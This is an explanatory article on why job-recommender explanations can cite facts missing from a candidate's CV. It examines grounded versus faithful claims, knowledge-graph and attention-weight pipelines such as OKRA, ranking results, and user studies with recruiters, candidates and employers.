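# Aligning generated explanations with source documents when they combine structured data and free text

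## Background: explanations written from a record and a document

Job recommender systems rank candidates for a vacancy, or vacancies for a candidate, and some also produce a short text explaining each suggestion. That text can draw on both structured data that an organisation keeps about a person, such as a list of skills in a database, and written documents, such as a CV. The two may contain different facts, so the text may give a reason that a reader cannot find in the document. Hospitals face the same problem when a program summarises a patient's history from diagnosis codes and clinical notes.

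Suppose a recruiter at a staffing agency has to fill an accounts assistant post. The agency's system ranks one candidate first, with the explanation that her three years of bookkeeping make her a strong match. The recruiter opens her CV to confirm this. It lists two office jobs and a diploma in business administration but doesn't mention bookkeeping.

This recruiter is imaginary, but people testing a mock-up recommender ran into the same problem. In *Explainable Multi-Stakeholder Job Recommender Systems*, Schellingerhout (2024) reports that they were confused by explanations that named a skill missing from the CV, and wondered where the information had come from.

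### The record and the document

A record is the structured data that an organisation holds about a person or an item, such as fields in a table, codes, and lists of skills or diagnoses. A document is free text that the reader can open and check. *OKRA* (Schellingerhout, Barile and Tintarev, 2025) used data from a recruitment agency that kept both. The records listed each candidate's previous jobs, skills, languages and driving licences, and each vacancy's working hours, required education and company name. The documents were the candidates' own accounts of their work and education, and the text of the vacancies.

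Organisations keep both structured records and free-text documents because each is useful for things the other does badly. A recruiter can filter a table for everyone who holds a forklift licence, but searching ten thousand CVs for the same information is slow and unreliable. A CV describes what someone did with a skill, and employers expect to receive one.

Facts also reach the record by several routes. *From Skill Extraction to Multistakeholder Recommendation* (2026), a framework for finding bias in job matching, lists three ways to fill a candidate's profile: software that reads the CV, a chatbot or interview, and manual entry. Only the software starts from the CV. An interview or a form can add facts the candidate never wrote down elsewhere, and Schellingerhout and colleagues note in the OKRA paper that CVs often omit details for brevity. This produces record-only items, which are facts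 present in the record but absent from the document.

Ignoring the record discards information and can make rankings much worse. On the agency's data, OKRA, which uses both sources, scored 0.769 on nDCG@10. This measure compares the first ten places of a ranking with the ideal order, gives the top places the most weight and reaches 1 for a perfect list. The best model that read only CVs and vacancy texts scored 0.407, and a random order scored 0.195. Part of the gap comes from OKRA's design, since a simpler model using the same combined data scored 0.653. Combining the sources does not always help. On a second dataset, from the Chinese recruitment site Zhaopin, the simpler model scored 0.435, slightly below random order and well below the best text-only model at 0.741, while OKRA scored 0.853.

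Because of hardware limits, Schellingerhout and colleagues gave OKRA only the first 96 tokens (words or pieces of words) of each text. This matters to anyone checking OKRA's reasons against a CV, because information later in the CV could reach the model only through the record.

A system can work without the record. In the system behind *Building Interpretable Feature Representations for Resume-Vacancy Matching by Distilling Production LLM Signals* (2026), a language model judges the fit from the job posting and the CV alone. Such a system cannot cite items that appear only in a record, but it cannot benefit from them either.

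### From a database row to a sentence

OKRA and several related systems combine tables with text by building a knowledge graph, in which named relations (edges) connect things (nodes). A row in a table of candidates' skills becomes a triple such as (candidate, has skill, bookkeeping). The vacancy adds another triple, (vacancy, requires skill, bookkeeping). Both triples contain the bookkeeping node, so a path links the candidate to the vacancy. Paths can also run through other people. In the graph from *Creating Healthy Friction* (Schellingerhout, Barile and Tintarev, 2024), a candidate could connect to a vacancy by sharing a skill with someone who had previously held the position.

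The model that scores the match also assigns attention weights to the parts of the graph. An attention weight is a number that a model gives each input as it computes its output, and designers often show it to users as the importance of that input. The default explanations in *Creating Healthy Friction* used only the three paths with the highest attention weights. Schellingerhout and colleagues warn that these weights run from 0 to 1 and are never negative, so a feature that counted heavily against a candidate could still have a weight of 0.9.

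A large language model then writes the sentences. This is a program, trained on a great deal of text, that responds to text with fluent prose; ChatGPT is the best-known example. Schellingerhout, Barile and Tintarev (2023), in *A Co-design Study for Multi-Stakeholder Job Recommender System Explanations*, gave ChatGPT the weighted graph, but not the CV, and asked for an easy-to-read summary of the graph.

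Newer systems follow the same plan. In *JobMatchAI* (2026), a platform for job search and candidate matching, the language model narrates "pre-computed scores and knowledge-graph evidence rather than raw documents". This is meant to stop the model from inflating a candidate's ranking while explaining it. The precaution is sensible, but it does nothing to ensure that a recruiter will find the same evidence in the CV.

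### Grounded claims and faithful claims

An explanation is generated text that gives reasons for a system's recommendation, prediction or summary. It usually contains several claims, which are statements that a reader can check separately. The sentence about the accounts assistant contains at least two claims, that she has done bookkeeping and that she did it for three years. A CV could support the first without showing the number of years.

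A claim is grounded if the document supports it. If the system had written that the candidate holds a diploma in business administration, the claim would be grounded, because the CV lists the diploma. The bookkeeping claim is not grounded. *JobMatchAI* uses the word differently, for explanations that rest on scores and graph evidence, which a recruiter cannot confirm from the CV alone.

To decide whether a document supports a claim, checking for entailment is stricter than searching for matching words. A text entails a claim if the claim must be true whenever the text is. If the CV had contained the line "kept the purchase and sales ledgers for a furniture wholesaler", that would entail that the candidate has done some bookkeeping, even though the line doesn't use the word, but not that they have done three years of it. The line "worked in the finance department" would entail neither claim,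 because some jobs in finance departments involve no bookkeeping.

A claim grounded in a document can still be false, because the document can be wrong. *Better Together* (2025), a study of AI-assisted recruitment, examined candidates for a post that required the web technologies React, JavaScript and CSS. The study counted a skill as misreported if the CV listed it but an AI interviewer gave the candidate the lowest grade for it, meaning the candidate answered no question about it correctly. *Better Together* also cites Henle and colleagues, who reported that more than half of applications contain deliberate skill inflation. An explanation that repeats an inflated skill from a CV is grounded in the CV but still misleads the employer.

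A claim is faithful if it accurately reflects what the model used to reach its output, whether or not that information appears in the document. If the system ranked the candidate first because of a bookkeeping entry in the agency's database, the claim about bookkeeping is faithful but ungrounded. If the explanation had instead praised her diploma, which is in the CV but had no influence on the ranking, the recruiter would find the diploma at once but be misled about why the system chose her. Improving groundedness can therefore reduce faithfulness, and vice versa.

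### Three failures that look the same

The recruiter can see only that the explanation mentions bookkeeping and the CV does not. This mismatch could have arisen in at least three ways.

The candidate may have done bookkeeping. She may have mentioned it to a consultant when she registered with the agency, and the consultant ticked a box, but she later left it off a one-page CV. The recommendation would then be sound, and the recruiter would merely lack the evidence for it.

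The record may also be wrong. Perhaps she once sold bookkeeping software, and the program that turned an older CV into a profile stored "bookkeeping" as a skill. *From Skill Extraction to Multistakeholder Recommendation* describes several ways such errors can arise, though it does not measure how often they do. Software can lose or distort skills, experience and certifications because of a CV's layout, language or formatting. A chatbot has to choose which questions to ask, how to summarise the answers and which facts to store as data. People who fill in forms by hand omit skills or misunderstand the categories. When the record contains an error, the language model may report it accurately and still misinform the recruiter.

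It is also possible that neither the CV nor the record mentions bookkeeping and that the language model added it, perhaps because accounts assistants so often have that skill. Researchers commonly call this a hallucination. A model can still make mistakes when it reads the CV. During a live pilot of the text-only system in *Building Interpretable Feature Representations for Resume-Vacancy Matching by Distilling Production LLM Signals*, recruiters recorded corrections to the model's judgements. The developers spent three weeks sorting these into recurring patterns, then changed the model's instructions for three features: the context in which a candidate had used a skill, the candidate's proficiency, and certifications. The corrections are evidence of misjudgement in general, which may include inventions, but a model can also misjudge a skill that the CV plainly states.

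The three histories call for different repairs. If the skill is real, the agency can show the recruiter where the entry came from or ask the candidate to update her CV. If the entry is false, the agency has to correct it in the database, or it will turn up again in the next recommendation. If the skill was invented, the agency has to change the step that writes the text. Anyone with access to the database can detect an invented skill, because it will not be there. Telling a true entry from a false one is harder because they look alike in the database, so somebody has to ask the candidate or test her. Checking the explanation against the CV alone cannot make either distinction, because it would flag the bookkeeping claim in all three cases, even when the claim is true.

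### Who checks, and what a missing item costs

Recruiters have the most obvious reason to check. In the 2023 interviews by Schellingerhout and colleagues, they wanted to read the CV and the vacancy for themselves even when an explanation made sense, and they also valued the text as material for persuading candidates and employers. If they cannot trace an item in an explanation, they lose at least a few minutes searching for it. The larger risk is that they repeat the bookkeeping claim to a client, turn out to be wrong and lose credibility, or that they drop the candidate because the claim looks false and lose a good match.

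Employers read explanations with a particular post in mind, sometimes one with hundreds of applicants. They need to know whether an applicant's experience suits the post, and they cannot judge that from a claim with no supporting passage. They may then interview someone unsuitable or reject someone who could have done the work.

The stakes are much higher for clinicians. A doctor who reads in a generated summary that a patient has diabetes, but finds no mention of it in the notes, has to search the rest of the chart or ask the patient, which delays the decision about treatment. Acting on a false diagnosis or disregarding a true one can harm the patient.

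Job seekers usually know better than anyone whether they have a skill, but it is hard for them to find out why a system attributed it to them. The candidates in the 2023 interviews had no access to the database, so the identification numbers in their explanations were of little use to them. A wrong entry can send a job seeker towards unsuitable vacancies or lower their standing with an employer without their ever knowing.

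In January 2026 Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik made a complaint of this kind when they sued Eightfold AI, whose software evaluates job applicants for large employers. In their *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* (2026) they allege that Eightfold collects "often inaccurate information" about applicants and scores them from 0 to 5. The plaintiffs say that the data include material from social media profiles and other online sources, and that applicants have no opportunity to correct mistakes, according to Bloomberg Government's *Eightfold AI Sued Over ‘Hidden’ Reports on Job Applicants* (2026). By April the case was before a federal court in California, according to *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026), a summary by the law firm Akin Gump. These are allegations, not findings, and they concern scores more than written explanations.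 But a record-only item can create the same grievance when an employer relies on data that the applicant did not put in the application and cannot inspect.

European Union law classes AI recruitment tools, including CV-sorting software, as high-risk. According to the European Commission, the rules for these systems apply from 2 December 2027, following the amendments in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

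## Theory: how an explanation comes to cite what the document lacks

The bookkeeping entry goes through several processing steps between the agency's database and the recruiter's screen, and each can introduce a mismatch with the CV. OKRA illustrates most of these steps. Schellingerhout and colleagues describe it only as far as the attention weights, so the example of the last step, in which a language model writes the text, comes from the system they built earlier for *Creating Healthy Friction*.

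### From the table to the sentence

First, software turns the rows of the tables into triples, taking each relation from the name of a table or column. It doesn't use the CV in this step, so a triple about the candidate's bookkeeping enters the graph even if she left bookkeeping out to keep her CV to one page.

An explanation can just as easily cite an outdated entry. Suppose a candidate last did bookkeeping fifteen years ago, no longer wants such work and has deleted it from her CV. The agency's table may still hold the row, and the triple (candidate, has skill, bookkeeping) has no date. *JobMatchAI* extracts a profile from an uploaded CV and displays it for the user to verify. This lets the user catch misreadings at upload, but not entries that go out of date later.

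Schellingerhout and colleagues also wrote rules that add new triples to the graph. Some concern levels of education, and others follow the International Standard Classification of Occupations (ISCO), which sorts jobs into groups and subgroups. Many inferred facts are harmless. A master's degree entails that the candidate has a higher education, for example, so that claim is grounded even if the CV never uses the phrase. Other inferences can add claims that the CV doesn't support. An agency might well assign the ISCO code for accounting and bookkeeping clerks to a clerk who has only ever processed invoices, and an explanation that treats the group's name as a description of her work would credit her with bookkeeping.

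The software then extracts a small graph from the large one for each pair of candidate and vacancy. It does this with random walks, which start at a node and follow randomly chosen edges for up to seven steps. Schellingerhout and colleagues preferred this to an exhaustive search because very distant connections add noise. In the earlier system, they took 50 walks per pair through a graph of more than 280,000 nodes, which had 5.6 neighbours each on average. If every node had exactly that many, about 170,000 different seven-step walks (5.6 to the power of 7) would start from each one, and 50 walks would cover very few of them. Which facts reach the model therefore depends partly on chance. A skill that appears in both the record and the CV may be left out while an item that appears only in the record is kept.

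When a walk passes through another person who once held the post, the system may cite that connection as a reason. Even a complete CV from the candidate could not support this claim, because it is about someone else.

Before OKRA scores the small graph, it turns each node into a list of numbers called an embedding. It handles texts and table entries differently. A language encoder reads the first 96 tokens of each CV or vacancy and averages the result into one embedding. In *conSultantBERT*, Lavi, Medentsiy and Graus (2021) report that CVs at the staffing company Randstad averaged 2,500 tokens and vacancies 2,100. If OKRA's CVs were as long, the encoder would read about 4% of a typical one. Schellingerhout and colleagues chose the opening because it usually contains a personal description and the candidate's latest work and education.

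Because OKRA's design allows for reasons against a match, an explanation can contradict unread text as well as omit it. If a vacancy requires a forklift licence, and the candidate's licence is mentioned on the second page of the CV but not in the record, the explanation could count the lack of a licence against a candidate who has one.

Because a single embedding represents the whole CV, an attention weight on the CV node can indicate that the CV mattered, but not which line of it did. The specific facts that an explanation can name, such as a skill or a former job, therefore come mostly from the tables, even where the CV contains the same facts.

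Some mismatches are only differences in wording between the record's standard label and the candidate's own description of the work. A recruiter who searches the CV for "bookkeeping", for example, will miss the line about purchase and sales ledgers. The record and the CV may even be in different languages. Lavi and colleagues put the share of English CVs in the Dutch market at about 10%. In OKRA, nodes without substantial text start with random embeddings, so two skills with nearly the same name start out unrelated, and the model has to learn any similarity from their connections in the graph.

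The earlier system then stored the three paths with the highest attention weights as JSON and passed them to ChatGPT to write the explanation. ChatGPT therefore had labels and numbers but no account of what the candidate did. When a language model turns (candidate, has skill, bookkeeping) into a natural sentence, it may add "extensive" or "in a busy office", partly because it learned from texts that contain more detail than the data behind them. It may also add a skill that usually appears with the ones listed.

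These routes matter for interpreting the confusion that Schellingerhout reported among people who tried the mock-up. The dataset had no CVs, so participants read ones that ChatGPT had written from the same work histories and skills as in the record. Schellingerhout and colleagues state that these CVs had the same information as the record, plus details such as company names and years of employment. Omissions by real candidates therefore cannot explain why skills were missing from the CVs. ChatGPT may have dropped some items when it wrote the CVs, or the missing facts may have come from inference, from other candidates or from the model that wrote the explanations. Schellingerhout gives no breakdown by cause.

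### Three sets of facts

Let U be the set of facts that the model used to reach its score, D the facts that the document supports, and E the facts that the explanation cites. Groundedness is the share of E that lies in D:

groundedness = |E ∩ D| / |E|

The bars denote the number of members in a set, and E ∩ D contains the facts in both E and D. If an explanation cites three facts and the CV supports two, its groundedness is two thirds.

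For an explanation to be faithful, E must lie within U, because otherwise the explanation cites something that played no part in the score. E must also include M, the subset of U containing the facts that mattered most. M can be defined in different ways. For instance, a fact could belong to M if the candidate would have fallen off the shortlist without it.

Suppose that one fact in M lies outside D, such as a bookkeeping entry that decided the ranking but is missing from the CV. A faithful explanation has to cite that entry, so at least one member of E is outside D and groundedness is below 1. A fully grounded explanation has to omit the entry, and with it the model's main reason. More generally, if k facts in M lie outside D, the groundedness of a faithful explanation cannot exceed 1 − k/|E|. With three cited facts, one of them a decisive item found only in the record, the limit is two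 thirds. Citing seven more facts that the CV supports would raise the limit to nine tenths, but the recruiter would then have to find the decisive fact among ten.

Even a perfect language model would not resolve this conflict. Better models can remove inventions (members of E that lie outside both U and D), but removing the conflict requires a change to D or U. The candidate can add bookkeeping to her CV, which enlarges D. The developers can stop the ranking model from using anything the CV doesn't support, which shrinks U and may make the rankings worse. If neither happens, the designer has to decide which requirement to relax. An explanation that cites the bookkeeping entry and labels it as coming from the agency's database is still ungrounded by this definition, but the recruiter knows not to look for the entry in the CV.

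The sets list facts but not where the model found them. If the candidate's diploma appears in the database and also near the end of her CV, OKRA can learn of it only from the database. A claim about the diploma still counts as both grounded and faithful. That is enough for a recruiter confirming the diploma, but not for a developer tracing an error, who needs to know which copy the model used.

### Attention as a guide to what the model used

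Nobody can read U or M directly off a neural network. OKRA and the earlier system use attention weights as a stand-in, and researchers have disputed for years whether that is justified.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested models on a range of language tasks and found that attention weights often failed to correlate with another measure of importance, based on how sensitive the output was to each input. They also found very different sets of weights that led to equivalent predictions, which makes it hard to present any one set as the reason for a prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that this conclusion depends on how explanation is defined, and that a fair test has to take the whole model into account. They found that the alternative weights did exist but performed poorly on a simple diagnostic test, so their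 existence did not prove the original weights useless.

Those experiments used models that read text. In *Faithful and Accurate Self-Attention Attribution for Message Passing Neural Networks*, Shin, Li and colleagues (2024) studied graph networks, which are closer to job recommenders of this kind. They note that information from an edge has to pass through later layers, where it may weaken. In their example, an edge has a weight of 0.9 in the first layer, but the second layer gives a weight of only 0.25 to what arrives by that route, so the contribution is 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225. The same edge also feeds the second layer directly with a weight of 0.25, which brings the total to 0.475. A plain average of the edge's two weights would ignore the weakening and give 0.575.

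To test both calculations, Shin and colleagues weakened one edge at a time, measured how far the model's confidence in its answer fell, and correlated those drops with the scores that each calculation had given the edges. On seven real networks, the correlations for the older of two designs were between 0.05 and 0.37 for plain averages and between 0.69 and 0.88 for the adjusted scores. For the newer design, GATv2, which OKRA uses in its explanation layers, they were between −0.06 and 0.06 for plain averages and between 0.03 and 0.27 for the adjusted scores. The adjusted scores did better at predicting whether weakening an edge would change the model's answer.

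None of the seven networks was a job graph, and OKRA combines GATv2 with other kinds of layer, so these figures can't be assumed to apply to it. Results also vary from model to model. *CVTA* (2026), which predicts measurements taken at irregular intervals, reports that removing the three variables with the least attention had almost no effect on the error. It takes this, together with a matching test on the three most attended variables, as evidence that its weights are faithful. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), which reviews the earlier studies, still concludes that raw weights are not enough to establish that an input caused an output. Schellingerhout and colleagues report no test of this kind for OKRA.

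This weakens the main argument for citing record-only items. Faithfulness is a good reason to mention a bookkeeping entry that the recruiter can't find, but only if the entry affected the ranking. If a high attention weight is the only evidence that it did, the recruiter may be puzzling over a fact that hardly mattered.

### What the record adds to the ranking

Developers could avoid the conflict by giving the model only the documents, but the ranking would lose any improvement that comes from the record. OKRA's comparison with text-only models is the most direct evidence here of how large that improvement is.

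The measure is nDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain). It divides each item's value by log₂(i + 1), where i is the item's position in the list, then adds up the results and divides the sum by the sum for the ideal order. A hire, for example, has a higher value than a try-out. If only one item on the list has any value, the score is 1 when that item is first, 0.63 when it is second, 0.5 when it is third and 0.29 when it is tenth. The number after the @ sign is how many positions are counted, starting from the top.

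| Model | What it used | Agency data, nDCG@10 | Agency data, nDCG@3 | Zhaopin data, nDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | Nothing | 0.195 | 0.108 | 0.449 |
| TF-IDF (compares weighted word counts) | Texts | 0.390 | 0.256 | 0.605 |
| conSultantBERT | Texts | 0.393 | 0.229 | 0.727 |
| e5 (general-purpose text encoder) | Texts | 0.407 | 0.233 | 0.741 |
| Simple graph model | Texts and record | 0.653 | 0.575 | 0.435 |
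| OKRA without its separate candidate and company layers | Texts and record | 0.681 | 0.612 | 0.644 |
| OKRA | Texts and record | 0.769 | 0.718 | 0.853 |

On the agency's data, OKRA's lead over the text-only models is largest at the top of the list, where recruiters look first. OKRA scored 0.718 on the first three places, while the best text-only model scored 0.256. On the first ten places, the simple graph model accounts for about two thirds of OKRA's lead over e5, and OKRA's more elaborate design accounts for the rest. The text-only models did much better on the Zhaopin data, which Schellingerhout and colleagues attribute to the more structured texts in that dataset.

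However, the text-only models saw only CVs and vacancies. The comparison did not test them with the record written out as plain text ("Skills: bookkeeping, Excel; licence: B"), or test OKRA without the structured data. Either test would have helped separate the value of the extra facts from the value of the graph design.

Input length was less of a handicap. On the agency's data, the two neural text models read up to 384 tokens of each text, four times OKRA's limit, and Schellingerhout and colleagues found that a higher limit did not improve the scores. With CVs as long as Randstad's, though, 384 tokens would be only about 15% of the text. Running conSultantBERT alone also tests it outside its intended role, because Lavi and colleagues designed it as one component of a larger recommender that would also use structured features.

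Training probably matters more. *ConFit v2* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested a text encoder from the same family as e5 on data from a hiring company. For ranking jobs, the encoder scored 0.256 on nDCG@10 with no further training, 0.409 with an earlier training method and 0.666 with the paper's own method. That method adds an imaginary ideal CV, written by a language model, to each vacancy's text. It also trains the encoder on near misses, meaning pairs that looked like good matches but probably weren't. OKRA's developers did fine-tune their text models, so 0.256 isn't the right baseline for them, and scores from different datasets can't be compared directly. Still, better training can evidently improve a text-only model a great deal, and OKRA's lead might shrink against a stronger one. *ConFit v3* (2026) has since improved on earlier matching systems by having language models re-rank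 the candidates.

The record would probably still have some advantage. Yu and colleagues examined 30 CV-vacancy pairs that their system had ranked too high and attributed 43% of these mistakes to reasons that appeared in neither document. An agency's database might contain some of the missing reasons, such as the hours a candidate can work. Others, such as an interviewer's impression, may not be written down anywhere.

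The agency's data therefore give good reason to think that the record is valuable, but not that staying with the documents accounts for the whole gap of 0.36 between OKRA and e5.

### A record with ten skills

Even a fairly complete CV can leave most explanations with something missing. Suppose that a record lists ten skills, the CV mentions seven of them, and the explanation cites three of the ten at random. There are 120 ways to choose three skills from ten, and 35 ways to choose all three from the seven in the CV. The chance that the explanation cites at least one missing skill is

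1 − 35/120 = 85/120, or about 71%.

On average, 70% of the cited skills are in the CV, but a recruiter who reads whole explanations would find at least one missing skill in 71% of them. Exactly one skill is missing from the CV in 52.5% of explanations, two in 17.5%, and all three in fewer than 1%.

Longer explanations are much more likely to cite a skill missing from the CV. The chance is 30% for an explanation that cites one skill and 92% for one that cites five. Completing the CV helps less than one might expect. If it mentions nine of the ten skills, an explanation that cites three still has a 30% chance of including the tenth.

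Real systems don't choose at random, and the bias could go either way. Candidates tend to list the skills that matter for the jobs they want, and a good recommender will pick out the same ones. Suppose that at each draw, any skill in the CV is three times as likely to be chosen as any skill outside it. The chance that all three cited skills are in the CV becomes

21/24 × 18/21 × 15/18 = 15/24,

so 37.5% of explanations cite something missing. With a tenfold preference the figure is still 14%.

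A preference for skills missing from the CV is also plausible. Our accounts assistant may have written her CV for office management jobs and left out the skill that makes her suitable for this post. The recommender finds her because of that skill, and then cites it. If skills outside the CV are three times as likely to be chosen, 94% of explanations contain at least one such skill. These cases should be more common in a system that uses the record to find people whom a CV search would miss than in one that mostly confirms what CVs already show.

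All of these percentages follow from invented numbers. The reasoning shows that mismatches can arise at every step, and that a conflict is unavoidable when an item found only in the record decides the ranking. Only a comparison of real records with real documents can show how many items they disagree about, how often such an item decides a ranking, and which of the routes is the most common.

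## What recruiters, job seekers and employers reported

The report that people were confused by skills missing from a CV comes from a series of studies at Maastricht University. Roan Schellingerhout, Francesco Barile and Nava Tintarev interviewed six people in 2023, then watched 30 people use a mock-up recommender in 2024. Both studies included candidates, recruiters and company representatives, who hire staff for their own employer.

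### Six interviews in 2023

Schellingerhout and colleagues interviewed two people from each group for about an hour each. The participants saw recommendations explained with a short text, a bar chart, and a graph of the paths between candidate and vacancy. One text presented user 4119 as a good fit for job 147542 because of a chain of roles from administrative commissioner to assistant to secretary and then to the job. It did not describe what the person had done in any of these roles.

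The recruiters found the texts useful but still wanted to read the CV and the vacancy before accepting a match. One complained that the text revealed very little about the candidate or the vacancy, and added that "it would be nice to check if it's actually right". The recruiters also said they would move a CV and vacancy to the top of their list if the explanation made sense. An explanation that wrongly lists bookkeeping among a candidate's skills could therefore lead a recruiter to read that CV before a better one, even if the recruiter checks every claim and discovers the mistake.

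The company representatives disagreed about how much to check the explanations. One distrusted the phrase "relevant experience", because the text gave no way to judge whether the experience was relevant to the vacancy. The other would trust a model that performed well enough and use the graph only as a sanity check.

Candidates wanted to read the vacancy and see which of their own skills had counted. One suggested a chart showing, for example, that experience with Excel had mattered and the ability to drive a truck had not. Interviewees also pointed out that the system might not know a candidate wants to work from home, and so might recommend a job the candidate would reject at once.

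The recruiters said they intended to check CVs, but the Zhaopin data included no written CVs, so nobody could observe them doing it. Schellingerhout and colleagues had also chosen explanations that looked sensible, which probably removed some of the claims most likely to puzzle a reader. They acknowledge that two people per group may not be representative. Part of their aim was to test a set of interview questions, which they used again the following year.

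### Thirty people and five recommendations

In a 2024 study, Schellingerhout and colleagues recruited ten candidates, ten company representatives and ten recruiters, partly through the staffing company Randstad. Candidates read a CV, imagined that it was theirs and picked the most interesting of five vacancies. Company representatives picked the best of five candidates for a vacancy, and recruiters looked for the best match between a vacancy and a list of candidates. Participants talked aloud as they worked, nearly all of them on a video call with their screens shared.

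Each person did the task twice with the same five items. The explanations used attention weights from the recommender, a graph network trained on the Zhaopin data, in one round and random weights in the other. The order of the rounds was random. After each round, participants rated how much the explanations helped them understand the recommendation (transparency) and make a decision (usefulness), and how much they trusted the system.

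Correctness scores ranged from 0 to 3 and depended on how far each item had progressed on Zhaopin, from no interaction to a successful match. The item that had progressed furthest counted as the right answer.

| Group | Weights | Correctness (0–3) | Time (seconds) | Transparency (1–10) | Usefulness (1–10) | Trust (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | Random | 1.10 | 262 | 7.60 | 7.30 | 7.02 |
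| Candidates | Real | 0.90 | 230 | 7.80 | 7.55 | 7.39 |
| Company representatives | Random | 1.10 | 539 | 7.05 | 6.80 | 6.70 |
| Company representatives | Real | 0.80 | 480 | 7.30 | 7.05 | 7.00 |
| Recruiters | Random | 1.80 | 299 | 6.70 | 5.85 | 5.35 |
| Recruiters | Real | 1.40 | 282 | 7.20 | 6.45 | 5.55 |
| Everyone | Random | 1.33 | 366 | 7.12 | 6.65 | 6.36 |
| Everyone | Real | 1.03 | 330 | 7.43 | 7.02 | 6.65 |

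With the real weights, people decided slightly faster and gave slightly higher ratings, but made worse choices. None of these differences was statistically significant in any group. Recruiters made the best choices and trusted the system least.

The study could have detected only very large effects. With ten people in each condition, this kind of test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 1.3 standard deviations. For the recruiters' trust scores, that is roughly two and a half points on a ten-point scale, and the observed difference was 0.2. Schellingerhout and colleagues also used the Mann-Whitney U test, which is meant for separate groups, although every participant gave a score in both conditions. A paired test would have compared each person's own scores, which removes the differences between generous and harsh raters.

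Seven of the 30 people changed their choice between rounds. The other 23 had the same correctness score both times, so the whole gap of 0.30 points per person (nine points in total) came from those seven. If all seven scored higher with the random weights, a split that uneven would occur by chance 1.6% of the time, compared with 12.5% if six did. The split cannot be worked out from the published averages, so it is unclear whether the real weights did any harm.

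The real explanations could have done harm even if they described the model accurately. The recommender was mediocre, with an nDCG of 0.606, and an accurate account of a poor match can still make the match look attractive. One participant chose the wrong candidate because the graph drew thicker lines to that person. The real explanations often gave one path a weight above 0.9, whereas the random ones spread the weight fairly evenly. People found it easier to follow their own judgement when no single path stood out.

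However, this experiment could not test whether grounding matters. Schellingerhout and colleagues state that the two conditions listed the same features and differed only in the weights. In the texts, which most people relied on, this meant a phrase such as "somewhat important" replaced "very important". If an explanation cited a skill that was missing from the CV, it did so in both conditions, so the small differences in trust don't show how such an error affects trust.

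### Facts that participants could not find

During the task and in the interviews afterwards, several people said the explanations were too generic and asked for explicit references to the CV or vacancy. Schellingerhout and colleagues give the example of a sentence stating that the vacancy requires two years of experience and that the candidate has them. They report that all three groups wanted a more direct connection to the text, for instance by using its exact phrases.

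Wanting specific reasons is slightly different from wanting grounded ones. To confirm the sentence about two years of experience, a recruiter would have to find those years in the CV. If they appear only in the database, the sentence is as hard to confirm as "relevant experience", even though it is more precise.

The 2024 study describes other kinds of confusion. Some explanations mentioned another candidate with similar skills who had once filled the post. Participants often found this weak or nonsensical, and it lowered their trust. They also struggled to understand why something they thought irrelevant had a high weight. Schellingerhout and colleagues suspect such items were reasons against a match, which the explanations did not mark as such. They do not mention participants puzzled by an item missing from the CV.

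That report appears in Schellingerhout's doctoral paper, published the same year, which summarises the same 30-person experiment. Its examples are work experience stored in the data but not written in the CV, and a skill that the person had not listed. Schellingerhout says that one of the main problems participants faced was connecting explanations to the source material, and concludes that the arguments "should be clearly grounded in the source material".

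Neither paper reports how many people were confused. According to the doctoral paper, "multiple participants" wanted a clear connection to the source, and people "tended to get confused" without one. That could mean three people or 25. It is also unclear whether recruiters, who check CVs for a living, noticed the problem more often than candidates.

Another difficulty is that Schellingerhout and colleagues had ChatGPT write the CVs from the lists of skills and jobs in the record, so the CVs should have included everything on those lists.

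One possible reconciliation is that the explanations drew on more data than the CVs did. The Zhaopin records also held each person's education, age, and preferred city and industry. If ChatGPT received only skills and work histories, an explanation could cite a degree or a preferred city that no CV mentioned. Such details would be real but found only in the records. This would not explain the doctoral paper's two examples, though, which were a skill and a job.

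Differences in wording may explain why some claims seemed unsupported to participants. ChatGPT had turned terse lists into fuller descriptions, and the data was originally in Chinese, while participants read everything in Dutch. Schellingerhout describes information as "not (directly) present" in the text, which would include facts that were there in other words. If so, the claims were grounded, but participants did not recognise the passages that supported them.

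ChatGPT may also have left some items out. Schellingerhout and colleagues do not describe checking the finished CVs against the lists item by item. Or a participant may have mistaken a sentence about another candidate's skill for a claim about the person on the screen. It is also possible that the doctoral paper's examples illustrate how such a mismatch can arise rather than record particular incidents.

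The published accounts fit all of these explanations, and more than one may be true. The researchers chose a limited number of examples by hand, so someone with the study materials could settle much of the question by checking whether each cited fact appears in the accompanying CV.

Role-play may have made the confusion worse for the participants playing candidates. A real candidate who reads that she has bookkeeping experience knows whether she does, whatever her CV says. These participants had only a CV they had just read, so they could not tell whether details the explanation added were true or invented. Some found it hard to decide on someone else's behalf. Recruiters and company representatives were in a more realistic position, since they often know an applicant only from documents, although at work they could have phoned the applicant to ask.

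### Supporting a decision or arguing for one

Schellingerhout and colleagues concluded more broadly from the 2024 study that explanations should help people decide, not try to convince them that the model is right. A persuasive explanation presents the reasons for a match, while one designed for decision support lists each option's strengths and weaknesses and leaves the person to weigh them.

Their main argument comes from how people used the texts. Participants picked out facts, such as a period of work experience, and judged for themselves how important each one was. Many company representatives and recruiters chose a candidate whose past work resembled the vacancy. They described this experience as the model's main reason even in the random condition, where it had a below-average weight. If people substitute their own reasons for the model's, there is little point in improving how the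 text presents the model's reasons. Polich's (2026) notes for a podcast interview with Schellingerhout, *Healthy Friction in Job Recommender Systems*, likewise describe participants using the explanations as sources of information.

The doctoral paper adds that the answers treated as correct may be wrong, because the labels used to train and test these systems often come from human recruiters, who can make mistakes. Schellingerhout argues that pressing people to agree with the system could therefore replace a good decision with a worse one.

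A third consideration is healthy friction, the papers' term for disagreement with the system that makes people think again. Participants experienced more of it with the real weights, which sometimes pointed firmly to an option they had not chosen. Random weights could nearly always fit what a person already believed.

The case against persuasion is reasonable, but the experiment supports only part of it. Schellingerhout calls it futile to try to persuade people that the model is correct, yet the participant who followed the thicker lines was persuaded, and wrongly. The texts may have failed to persuade others because "somewhat" and "very" are easy to overlook. There is also no sign that the friction improved decisions, since people chose no better with the real weights. A fair test would compare a persuasive explanation with a balanced one, but this study used explanations of only one design.

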